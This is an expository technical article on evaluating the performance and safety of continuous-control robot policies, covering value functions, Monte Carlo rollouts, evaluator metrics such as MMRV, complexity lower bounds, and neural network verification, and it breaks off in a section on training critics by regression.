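# Learned approximators for evaluating the safety and performance of continuous-control policies

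## What it means to evaluate a continuous-control policy

A continuous-control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into real-valued commands for its motors or other actuators. The measurements may be joint angles, speeds or camera images, and the commands may be torques, a steering angle or the opening of a valve. In current work the rule is usually a neural network, which engineers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by imitation of recorded demonstrations. Evaluating the policy means finding out how well it does its task, how often it fails, and how bad the outcome can be under adverse conditions. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for systems of realistic size, so engineers estimate them by running the policy many times and recording the results, or by training another network, called a learned approximator,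 to predict them.

### A humanoid that must stay standing

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron et al., 2018) introduces a set of simulated benchmark tasks, one of which features a simplified human body with 21 joints. Its state, meaning everything the simulator needs to compute what happens next, consists of 54 numbers for positions and velocities. The policy receives 67 numbers and outputs 21, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. At each time step, the simulator also produces a reward between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the body is doing what the task requires. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so the total score is between 0 and 1,000.

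The 67 numbers in the observation are enough to reconstruct this body's state, so the observation can stand in for the state. A camera on a real robot leaves part of the state hidden. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) points out that most work on learning from logged data treats the observation as if it were the state.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) turned the standing task into a safety test. They ended a run and counted it as a catastrophic failure if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. Each run began from a pose drawn at random from about 60 million standing poses collected from a separately trained policy. The worked numbers below combine their failure rule with the Control Suite's scale, so a run earns at most 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, and nothing after a fall.

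### States, rewards and values

The state at step $t$ is $s_t$, and the action is $a_t$, here the 21 joint commands. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a probability density over actions given the state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The transition density $p(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the distribution of the next state $s'$. It depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. Because states are continuous, the probability of landing on any exact point is normally zero, but integrating the density over a region gives the probability of landing there. The reward is a function $r(s,a)$, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, which for the humanoid is the pool of standing poses.

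A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ below one:

$$R=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.995$, a reward 200 steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of $1/(1-0.995)=200$.

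Two value functions describe what a fixed policy can expect. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy chooses every action. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the first action is $a$, whatever the policy would have done, and the policy chooses from then on:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid s_0=s],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid s_0=s,\;a_0=a].$$

Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions gives back $V^\pi(s)$.

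The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. In words, a state is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the system goes next. In symbols, for a fixed policy,

$$V^\pi(s)=\int \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\int p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\,ds'\Big]da,$$

and for state and action together,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\int p(s'\mid s,a)\int \pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,da'\,ds'.$$

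Van Hasselt's *Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* distinguishes the Bellman equation for a fixed policy from the Bellman optimality equation. The optimality equation describes the best possible policy, so it takes a maximum over actions where the fixed-policy equation averages over the policy's choices. Evaluation requires only the fixed-policy equation, which is linear in the unknown value function.

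The equation can be solved by hand for a simplified humanoid that earns 1 per step while standing, falls with probability $q$ on each step, and earns nothing after a fall. All standing states have the same value $V$, so the equation reduces to $V=1+\gamma(1-q)V$, which gives $V=1/(1-\gamma(1-q))$. With $\gamma=0.995$, $V$ is 200 if the humanoid never falls and about 167 if $q=0.001$. The value drops by only a sixth, even though a humanoid with $q=0.001$ falls in about 63% of 1,000-step runs ($1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$). The drop is small because discounting gives so little weight to late rewards that a late fall barely reduces the discounted return.

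The same effect complicates comparisons between a trained value network and a benchmark score. Tassa and colleagues report the plain sum of rewards over 1,000 steps, while the learning agents they tested use the discounted return internally. The plain sum has a maximum of 1,000 and the discounted return, at this discount, a maximum of 200, and the two measures can rank the same pair of policies differently. With a fixed time limit, the value of a pose also depends on how many steps remain, so the state has to include the time.

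### Average return, failure probability and worst outcome

People who ask whether a policy is good may have any of three quantities in mind. The average return is the value function averaged over starting states, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim d_0}[V^\pi(s_0)]$. The failure probability is the chance that a rollout enters a set $F$ of states that the tester has declared to be failures:

$$p_{\text{fail}}(\pi)=\Pr\big(s_t\in F\ \text{for some}\ t\le T\big).$$

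The worst outcome is what happens when an opponent chooses the disturbances, within limits. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) holds the system and its environment fixed, so that a sequence of disturbances $x$ (pushes, gusts, sensor errors) determines the whole trajectory, and looks for the $x$ that minimises a measure of safety $c(x)$. For the humanoid, a natural choice of $c$ is the safety margin, the lowest head height during the run minus 0.7 metres, which is negative if the body falls.

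The failure probability weights a rare, hard push by how likely it is, whereas the worst outcome counts it in full as long as it is in the allowed set. The worst outcome therefore means little without a stated limit on how hard the opponent may push. Corso and colleagues also list an intermediate problem, finding the most likely disturbance that causes a failure.

The table uses invented numbers for three humanoid policies to show how much the answers can differ. We assume that any fall happens halfway through the run and so halves its return. The last column is for a humanoid that starts upright and receives the most damaging push of up to 40 newtons.

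| Policy | Return without a fall | Runs with a fall | Average return | Margin under the worst push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 1 in 100 | 975.1 | negative (falls) |
| B | 950 | 1 in 100,000 | 950.0 | negative (falls) |
| C | 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 900.0 | +0.5 m |

Policy A has the highest average reward but falls a thousand times as often as policy B. Each fall lowers its reward by 490 points, but it falls in only one run in a hundred, so falls reduce its mean by only 4.9 points. In every run where it stays upright, its straighter posture earns 30 points more than B's. Policy B has the lowest failure probability, but a well-timed push can still knock it over. Policy C has a wide, braced stance that earns less reward. It is the only one that no permitted push can topple, although it falls from awkward starting poses more often than B does.

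A designer can include failures in the reward by subtracting a penalty for each fall, and Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid with such a penalty. In the table, a penalty above roughly 2,500 points would rank B above A. The average would then depend on a few rare runs, which makes it much harder to measure.

The probability of failure is a value function: it equals the expected undiscounted return when the reward is 1 on the first entry into $F$ and 0 otherwise. This identity, which Uesato and colleagues use, allows methods built to predict reward to predict failure as well. The worst outcome can't be written as an expected return in this way, because it is a minimum over disturbances rather than an average.

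### Monte Carlo evaluation

The baseline for every approximator is to run the policy many times and average. Draw a starting state from $d_0$. Feed it to the policy, apply the resulting action, let the simulator or the real robot move one step, and add the reward, multiplied by $\gamma^t$ if the return is discounted. Continue until the body falls or the time runs out, and note the return $R_i$ and whether a failure occurred. After $n$ independent rollouts the estimates are

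$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R_i,\qquad \hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\text{number of failed rollouts}}{n}.$$

In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Le Paine and colleagues (2021) run the same loop with a learned model instead of the simulator, which introduces the model's own errors.

Plain Monte Carlo gives unbiased estimates, meaning that they average out to the true value over many repetitions. It requires no knowledge of the network's internals or the physics. The typical error of $\hat J$ is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return from run to run. This formula does not depend explicitly on the number of state dimensions.

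For policy A, $\sigma$ is about 49 points, so 100 rollouts give the average return to within about 5 points. The same 100 rollouts have a 37% chance of containing no fall. The true worst outcome is at least as bad as the worst one seen in random runs. An approximator is worth using if it reaches the same accuracy with fewer runs of the real system, or gives a usable answer where such runs are too dangerous or too expensive.

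Researchers also use Monte Carlo estimates as the "true" values for checking other methods. Uesato and colleagues ran a humanoid policy 20 million times to obtain a reference failure probability accurate to about 20%.

### Measures of an evaluator's quality

Here, an evaluator is any procedure that assigns an estimated value to each policy. Testing an evaluator requires several policies with known true values. We can test three imaginary evaluators, X, Y and Z, on the earlier policies A, B and C, whose true average returns round to 975, 950 and 900.

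| | A | B | C | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret at 1 | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 975 | 950 | 900 | | | | |
| X | 940 | 955 | 905 | 15 | 0.5 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Y | 970 | 905 | 925 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Z | 675 | 650 | 600 | 300 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, averaged here over the policies. For X, the absolute errors are 35, 5 and 5, so the mean is 15.

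Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) depends only on the order of the policies, not on the sizes of their values. With $K$ policies and $d_i$ the difference between policy $i$'s true rank and its estimated rank, it equals $1-6\sum d_i^2/(K(K^2-1))$ when there are no ties. The true order is A, B, C. X puts B first, A second and C third, so the differences are 1, 1 and 0 and the coefficient is $1-12/24=0.5$. Y swaps B and C instead, so its coefficient is also 0.5.

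Regret at 1 is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that the evaluator ranks first. It is 25 points for X, which ranks B first, and zero for Y, whose mistake is further down the list. When the evaluator is used to choose a shortlist of $k$ policies, regret at $k$ is the true value of the best policy overall minus that of the best policy on the shortlist.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this metric takes the largest true gap between it and any policy that the evaluator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Evaluator X misorders policies A and B, whose true gap is 25, so its MMRV is $(25+25+0)/3\approx 16.7$. Evaluator Y misorders B and C, whose true gap is 50, so its MMRV is $(0+50+50)/3\approx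 33.3$. The two evaluators have the same rank correlation, but Y's MMRV is twice as high because the policies it misorders are twice as far apart.

Evaluator Z scores every policy 300 points too low but ranks them perfectly. It is as good as the true values for choosing among candidates, but useless for deciding whether the chosen policy is fit to deploy. Prudencio and colleagues likewise note that tuning and early stopping need only relative values, whereas deployment may require an absolute one.

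Many robotics papers also report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely estimates and true values follow a straight line. Li and colleagues object to relying on it alone because it penalises an evaluator that ranks policies correctly if its estimates follow a curve against the true values, and because it varies with the noise in the real trials when policies are nearly equal in quality. Current practice is to report several measures together. For example, *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) reports rank correlation, MMRV and a normalised regret for a method that ranks successive saved versions of a robot policy. The true value of each version is its success rate, the probability that a run reaches a goal state before time runs out.

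Viola (2026) proved in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that the regret from choosing the policy with the highest estimate is at most $K$ times the MMRV, and at most $K/2$ times if no other policy ties for that estimate. The tighter bound holds because, if the choice is wrong, the chosen policy and the truly best policy each contribute a violation at least as large as the regret, and the MMRV averages $K$ such terms. For X, the bound is $1.5\times 16.7=25$, which equals the actual regret. For Y, the bound is 50, although the actual regret is zero.

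Correlation gives a much weaker guarantee. With $K$ policies, a Pearson correlation $r$ excludes the worst possible choice only if $1-r^2$ is below about $2.92/K$, so a correlation of 0.9 no longer excludes it once there are fifteen policies. These are worst cases over all evaluators with the stated score, and a typical loss may be far smaller.

The MMRV can also mislead when the test covers several tasks. It compares policies within each task, but the choice of a single policy for all tasks depends on averages across them. An evaluator that exaggerates the differences between policies on one task can put those averages in the wrong order, even if it ranks the policies correctly on every task. Viola constructs a case with three policies and three tasks in which the MMRV is zero but the evaluator gives the worst policy the highest average, so choosing by that average loses 20 percentage points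 of success rate.

Absolute error is a poor measure of accuracy for rare failures. An evaluator that reported a failure probability of zero for policy B would have an absolute error of only 0.00001, but it would miss that the policy can fail at all. Uesato and colleagues therefore measure how many runs an evaluator needs for its estimate to fall within a given factor of the true probability with 95% confidence. Their main experiments use a factor of three. An estimate of the worst outcome usually has no reference value to be compared with, though a single discovered failure can be checked by replaying it.

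## Why exact evaluation is out of reach in high dimensions

For a fixed policy the Bellman equation is linear, and computers solve linear equations well. To make the problem finite, one usually divides the state space into cells and solves for one value per cell. For a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, this takes a moment on a laptop, and a finer grid makes the answer as accurate as needed. For a robot the number of cells is far too large, because each additional state variable multiplies it. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality, a phrase that *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Rust, 1996) traces to Richard Bellman's 1957 book on dynamic programming.

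### Counting the cells

The table uses ten points per dimension and stores one 8-byte number in each cell.

| System | State dimensions | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 100 | 800 bytes |
| Arm with three joints | 6 | $10^6$ | 8 megabytes |
| Drone | 12 | $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes |
| Humanoid, joints only | 42 | $10^{42}$ | $8\times10^{42}$ bytes |
| Humanoid, full state | 54 | $10^{54}$ | $8\times10^{54}$ bytes |

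The humanoid's state includes a position and a velocity for each of its 21 joints, or 42 numbers. Another twelve describe where the whole body is, which way it faces, and how fast both are changing.

Ten points per dimension is coarse, since a joint with a range of 100 degrees gets cells 10 degrees wide. Two points per dimension would distinguish only "low" from "high", and the full humanoid would still have $2^{54}$ cells, or about $1.8\times10^{16}$. Storing them would take 144 petabytes.

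To solve the Bellman equation, the computer also needs the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. The drone's $10^{12}$ cells form $10^{24}$ pairs, so there are far more probabilities to store than values. A real drone can reach only nearby cells in one step, so most of these probabilities are zero, but a method that works for every system can't assume that.

Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that exact dynamic programming works on problems that are small or can be made smaller, while larger problems are handled by methods that learn from sampled transitions and have weaker convergence guarantees. In Rawat's simulations, the exact method generally matched or beat the learned one where both could run.

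### A lower bound for every deterministic method

*The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) proved that, for a broad class of problems, no deterministic scheme needs far fewer cells than a uniform grid.

In their setting the state is a point in the cube $[0,1]^n$ and the action a point in $[0,1]^m$. The transition density $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and the cost of each step are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they change by at most a constant $K$ times the distance between the points compared. The cost is also bounded. (Chow and Tsitsiklis minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes only a sign.)

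The algorithm gets information about the system by querying an oracle. Each query is a triple of next state, current state and action, and the oracle returns the density and the cost at that point. The algorithm can base each query on earlier answers, and it does arithmetic with infinite precision. It must return a function that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value at every state, and it must succeed on every problem in the class. The proof counts only queries, so its result does not depend on the computer's speed.

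The argument is easiest to follow in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988), where the state has one dimension and there is only one action, so the problem is to evaluate a fixed policy.

In one simple system, the next state is uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$, whatever the current state, and the cost equals the state. The transition density is then 1 for every pair of current and next states. These pairs form a unit square, which can be divided into cells of width $\delta$ so that each column covers a small range of current states. If the algorithm has queried points in at most a quarter of the cells, then at least half of the columns have at least half of their cells unsampled.

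We change the density only in those unsampled cells. In each such column, we add a small pyramid in the lower half of the unsampled cells and subtract an equal pyramid in the upper half. The density still integrates to one, and it stays within the Lipschitz limit because each pyramid's height is proportional to its width.

The altered system moves slightly more often to low states, which have low cost. A column has on the order of $1/\delta$ pyramids, and each shifts a probability of order $\delta^2$ over a distance that does not shrink with $\delta$. The expected cost of the next step therefore falls by an amount of order $\delta$. The same reduction recurs at every later step, so the value changes by an amount of order $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

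Every query the algorithm makes returns the same answer for both systems, so it returns the same function for both. If their true values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, that function is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of them. A correct algorithm must therefore sample more than a quarter of the cells of some width $\delta$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$.

With $n$ state dimensions and $m$ action dimensions, a cell covers a small range of next states, current states and actions. It is a box in $2n+m$ dimensions, and the number of queries is at least of order

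$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}.$$

This form assumes a mixing condition: some set of states must be reachable in one step from every state under every action, so that the effect of the starting state soon washes out. A robot that stays down after a fall violates it. Without mixing, Chow and Tsitsiklis obtain the larger bound

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}.$$

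The second proof starts from a system with two regions, in which the state never leaves the region it starts in. The cost is 1 per step in one region and 0 in the other. In the altered system, the state crosses between regions with a probability of order $\delta$ per step. Over a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the probability of a crossing is of order $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and each crossing changes the remaining cost by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

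The simplified humanoid, which earns 1 per step until it falls, behaves the same way. With $\gamma=0.995$, an overlooked fall probability of $q=0.0001$ per step lowers its value from 200 to 196, because a small $q$ is multiplied by roughly $1/(1-\gamma)^2=40{,}000$. Chow and Tsitsiklis also treat processes that can stop, as the humanoid's run does, and the squared form applies to those processes even with mixing.

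These bounds are tight, because a sufficiently fine grid needs the same number of queries up to a constant factor. Chow and Tsitsiklis also give an algorithm that solves the problem on a coarse grid and then refines it. Its total arithmetic exceeds the squared bound by a factor of at most order $1/(1-\gamma)$. A grid is therefore close to the best possible deterministic method for this class of problems.

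### The cost of evaluating a fixed policy

One might hope that the cost comes from the search for good actions and that judging a given policy is cheap. At the end of the 1989 paper, Chow and Tsitsiklis remark that their results and proofs remain true when the density and the cost do not depend on the action, with $m$ replaced by 0. Evaluation alone therefore costs at least of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n}.$$

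For a drone with $n=12$, halving the permitted error multiplies the work by $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 halves $1-\gamma$, which is squared in the bound, so the work grows by a factor of $2^{48}$. For the full humanoid, with $n=54$, halving the error multiplies the work by $2^{108}$, or about $3\times10^{32}$. The bound doesn't specify the constants, so it gives growth rates but not an absolute number of operations.

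The same bounds hold when the error only has to be small on average over the state space, rather than at every state, because the altered system differs from the original by a similar amount over a fixed share of all states. Chow and Tsitsiklis expected a lower exponent if higher derivatives of the density and the cost function are also bounded. This extra smoothness assumption helps little with legged robots, since forces jump when a foot strikes the ground.

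The bound applies to the hardest problem in the class, and a particular system may be much easier. If the dynamics are linear, the reward is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, the value function is quadratic and can be found by solving a matrix equation whose size grows modestly with the number of dimensions. Any method that succeeds on a large nonlinear robot must likewise exploit some regularity of that robot and its policy, even if no one can identify it. Training a critic assumes, without a guarantee, that such regularity exists.

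### When the number of action dimensions matters again

Because the policy supplies the action during evaluation, the humanoid's 21 joint commands affect the exponent only indirectly, through the position and velocity that each joint adds to the state.

The term $m$ returns to the exponent when the calculation includes a search over actions. Finding the best policy for the humanoid has an exponent of $2\times54+21=129$, compared with 108 for evaluating a given policy. Searching for the worst disturbance has the same mathematical form. An opponent chooses a push at each step, and the Bellman equation takes a minimum over pushes instead of a maximum over commands. Here $m$ is the number of dimensions of the disturbance, so a horizontal push on the torso, which has two components, gives an exponent of 110.

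The number of action dimensions also matters when an engineer evaluates a policy using data from another policy. The importance weight of a logged action is the ratio of its density under the new policy to its density under the old one. If the joint commands are independent, this ratio is a product with one factor per joint. Suppose both policies add Gaussian noise of the same size to every command, and their mean commands differ by half a standard deviation for each joint. The average squared weight is then $e^{0.25}\approx1.28$ for one joint and $e^{5.25}\approx190$ for 21 joints. With 21 joints, about 190 logged actions carry as much information as one action from the new policy, and over several steps the factors for each step multiply too.

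### What random rollouts can estimate

Monte Carlo evaluation avoids the exponential cost because it estimates only one number, the average return. If the returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of $N$ independent rollouts misses the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat J-J|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $N=\ln 40/(2\times0.05^2)\approx738$, or about 740 rollouts. This number does not depend on the number of state dimensions, so 740 rollouts suffice for both a pendulum and a humanoid. A humanoid rollout takes more computing time because the body is harder to simulate, but that time does not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

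On the humanoid's scale of 1,000 points, an error of 0.05 is 50 points, ten times the 5 points that 100 rollouts gave for policy A in the earlier example. The error is larger because the inequality assumes nothing about the spread of the returns, whereas policy A's returns hardly varied.

Halving the allowed error requires four times as many rollouts, about 2,950. Comparing many policies requires only modestly more rollouts of each. To estimate all 20 policies to within 0.05 at the same joint confidence, an engineer needs about 1,340 rollouts per policy.

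Rollouts differ from the deterministic algorithms of the lower bound in two ways. First, they are random, whereas the proof places its pyramids in cells that the algorithm has not sampled, which requires knowing in advance where the samples fall. Second, they use a simulator that draws next states from the density itself, so the draws concentrate where the density is high without any need to search for those regions.

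In *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, Chen and Wang (2017) show that the lower bound on running time depends on how the transition probabilities are stored. For a problem with finite numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$, any algorithm using an ordinary table, even a randomised one, needs time of at least order $S^2A$ to reliably find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. If the table holds cumulative sums, from which a program can draw next states immediately, the lower bound drops to order $SA/\varepsilon$, apart from a factor that depends on the discount.

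The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* illustrate the gap with a needle-in-a-haystack example. Suppose an action leads with certainty to one state, so its row of the table contains one 1 and the rest zeros. A program has to read on the order of $S$ entries to find the 1, while one draw from a simulator gives the next state.

Simulation does not remove the curse of dimensionality from computing the complete value function. When a continuous system is divided into cells, $S$ grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Computation proportional to $S$ therefore has roughly half the exponent of computation proportional to $S^2$, but it is still infeasible at $n=54$. The 740 rollouts estimate the value of only one starting distribution. Another starting pose needs another 740, and a table of the humanoid's values would need 740 for every cell.

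We must therefore use the sampled states to estimate values at the others, which is a function approximation problem. Rust cites a 1988 proof by Traub, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski that randomness does not help approximate general functions of many variables. A critic network trained on rollouts can be accurate, but no practical number of rollouts guarantees accuracy for every smooth value function.

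### Rust's random grid

Rust looked for a method that gives values at all states without a grid that grows exponentially with dimension. His method applies to problems with a continuous state and a finite number of actions. It covers evaluation of a fixed policy, which is the case of a single action.

The method draws $N$ states $s_1,\dots,s_N$ uniformly at random from the cube and keeps them for the whole calculation. It then solves a Bellman equation in which the system can move only to these points:

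$$\hat V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_k(s,a)\,\hat V(s_k)\Big],\qquad w_k(s,a)=\frac{p(s_k\mid s,a)}{\sum_{i}p(s_i\mid s,a)}.$$

Repeated substitution gives the values at the $N$ points. The same formula then gives a value at any other state, because its right-hand side depends only on the reward, the density and the $N$ stored values. The method therefore does not need to interpolate between the points, which would reintroduce the curse of dimensionality.

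Rust assumes that the reward is Lipschitz continuous with a constant $K_r$ and that the transition density changes smoothly with the current state, with a constant $K_p$ that also bounds the density itself. Under these conditions the expected largest error over all states falls as $1/\sqrt N$. For a problem with an infinite horizon, the total work is at most of order

$$\frac{|A|^5\,n^4\,K_r^4K_p^4}{|\log\gamma|\,(1-\gamma)^8\,\varepsilon^4}.$$

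Halving the error multiplies this bound by 16 in any dimension, whereas the deterministic factor for the drone was 17 million. The polynomial can still be large, since the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^8$ alone is about $2.6\times10^{18}$ when $\gamma=0.995$.

Rust's theorem does not extend to continuous actions. Maximising a general function of many variables is an optimal control problem with a single state and a single time step, and Yudin and Nemirovsky proved in 1977 that randomness does not make this maximisation easier. The theorem therefore does not help with finding the best joint commands for a humanoid, or the worst push it could receive.

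### The criticism of Rust's assumptions

The bound is polynomial in the number of dimensions only if $K_r$ and $K_p$ do not grow exponentially. Rust said that polynomial growth was acceptable. Later critics asked which systems meet the condition on $K_r$ and $K_p$; most robots do not.

Suppose the current state confines each of the humanoid's 54 state variables to a known tenth of its range at the next step. This is a mild assumption, since a joint barely moves in a few hundredths of a second. The region the system can reach then fills at most $10^{-54}$ of the cube, so the density averages at least $10^{54}$ over that region, and $K_p$ is at least $10^{54}$. If points are drawn uniformly from the cube, every point in any feasible sample will almost certainly miss the region, and the weights $w_k$ will carry no information about where the body is going.

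In *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, Bray (2022) calls this needle-in-the-haystack problem the method's Achilles heel and notes that Rust himself had described it in a companion paper. Bray also credits Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000, *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*) with observing that Rust's result matters only if the smoothness constants grow no faster than a polynomial. Kristensen and colleagues (2021) reported that the variance of Rust's method rises dramatically with the number of state variables.

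Bray's own result is that the remaining class is narrow. The logarithm of the density's peak is at least the sum, over all $n$ state variables, of how far each variable's distribution departs from uniform. If the peak grows only polynomially with $n$, its logarithm grows like $\log n$, so the sum can grow no faster than that. Only about $\log n$ of the variables can therefore depend in any important way on the previous state and action, and the others must behave almost like fresh random noise at every step.

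The same limit holds if the method only has to be accurate on average over the states. Drawing the points from a better distribution, for example from states that the policy often visits, does not help either. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) extends the result to any sampling distribution. Nearly all variables must then follow that distribution, whatever the previous state was. A robot's joint angles depend heavily on where the joints were a moment earlier, so the theorem, though correct, does not make evaluating robot policies computationally easy.

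Ordinary rollouts do not have this weakness because the dynamics produce each next state, so it lands inside the narrow region. However, a rollout gives information only about states near its path.

### Rare failures and worst cases

The failure probability is also an average, so the number of rollouts needed to estimate it to a given accuracy doesn't depend on dimension either. But rare failures require much greater accuracy. An estimate with an error of 0.05 is useless for a policy that falls once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 740 rollouts of such a policy has a 0.7% chance of containing any fall, and seeing no falls in 740 rollouts excludes only failure rates above about 0.4%.

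If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of $N$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 100,000, this chance must be at most 0.05 at $p=0.00001$, which gives

$$N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)}\approx 300{,}000.$$

All 300,000 runs must be free of failures. With one fall, the same claim needs about 474,000 runs in total. If the engineer then retrains the policy to fix the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. On a physical robot, 300,000 runs of 25 seconds take 87 days without a pause. The claim also holds only for the distribution of starting states and disturbances used in the test. Methods that steer tests towards likely failures can reduce these numbers considerably.

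Averaging cannot establish a worst case. For example, a push might have six adjustable quantities: timing, two angles for direction, strength, height on the body and duration. If the humanoid falls only when each of the six lies in one particular tenth of its range, the dangerous pushes fill a millionth of the permitted set. About three million random pushes are then needed for a 95% chance of finding one, and each further quantity that must lie in a particular tenth of its range multiplies that number by ten.

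No matter how many random pushes the robot survives, the tests may have missed a small region of dangerous ones. To rule this out, the tester needs a limit on how fast the safety margin can change between neighbouring pushes, and tests spaced closely enough to leave no gaps. These tests form a grid over disturbances, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the grid over states does.

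### What is known about verification and reachability

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. A verifier takes a network's weights and tries to prove that no input in a given set produces a forbidden output. For the humanoid, it might check whether any observation within stated limits makes the policy command more than 90% of the knee's maximum torque.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, define the reachability problem as deciding whether some permitted input to a network produces an output of interest. One list of linear inequalities describes the permitted inputs and another describes the outputs of interest. The network's nodes have piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,x)$.

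Sälzer and Lange prove that this problem is NP-complete. A "yes" answer is therefore easy to check given the right evidence, but no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and one would exist only if every problem in NP had one. Katz and colleagues had announced the same result earlier, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed. For example, Katz and colleagues did not show that an input which answers the question can always be written in a reasonable number of digits.

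The difficulty comes from the kinks in the activation functions. Each ReLU node is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the problem can be solved quickly with linear programming. But $k$ nodes have up to $2^k$ combinations of states, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 nodes. If the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Otherwise it is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases are restricted to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

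This theorem covers a single pass through the network, from one observation to one command. Whether the robot falls depends on a thousand passes, with the physics acting between them. If the physics were also piecewise linear, one could chain a thousand copies of the policy and physics into one deep network, and the theorem would apply to the whole run. But real rigid-body dynamics contain sines and products of speeds, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and verifiers can answer many specific questions about small networks. Sälzer and Lange note, though, that all known algorithms scale poorly to networks of the size used in practice.

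Some questions about systems that evolve over unlimited time are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in finite time in every case. *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1999) proves that basic questions about simple nonlinear systems are either undecidable or computationally intractable. These systems include simple hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as a walking robot does when a foot lands. The questions concern stability (roughly, whether the state settles down) and controllability (whether inputs can steer the state to a target). The results do not cover failure probabilities or average returns.

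Their 2000 survey describes a system that multiplies its state by one of two matrices at each step. It is undecidable whether some finite sequence of choices, of any length, yields a product that shrinks every state to zero when repeated. Whether every sequence yields such a product is closer to a safety guarantee, since it lets an opponent make the choices. In 2000 nobody had found an algorithm for this second question or proved that none exists.

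A time limit makes the first question decidable, because a computer can try every sequence up to that length. Blondel and Tsitsiklis think the exponential running time is probably unavoidable. A run of 1,000 steps with two choices at each step has about $10^{301}$ possible sequences.

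## Critics that estimate task performance

A critic is a network that estimates the return a given policy will collect from a state, or from a state and an action. Most critics are built to improve a policy during training, and their use for evaluation is a by-product. This kind of training is called an actor-critic method, where the policy is the actor. The methods below assume that the engineer can still run the policy to collect new rollouts for training and checking the critic.

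### Regression on observed returns

The most direct way to train a critic is ordinary regression. The engineer runs the policy and, for each visited state $s_t$, records the return collected from that step onward, $G_t=\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$. An optimiser then adjusts the critic's weights $w$ to reduce the average squared gap between prediction and return:

$$L_{\text{MC}}(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V_w(s_i)-G_i\big)^2.$$

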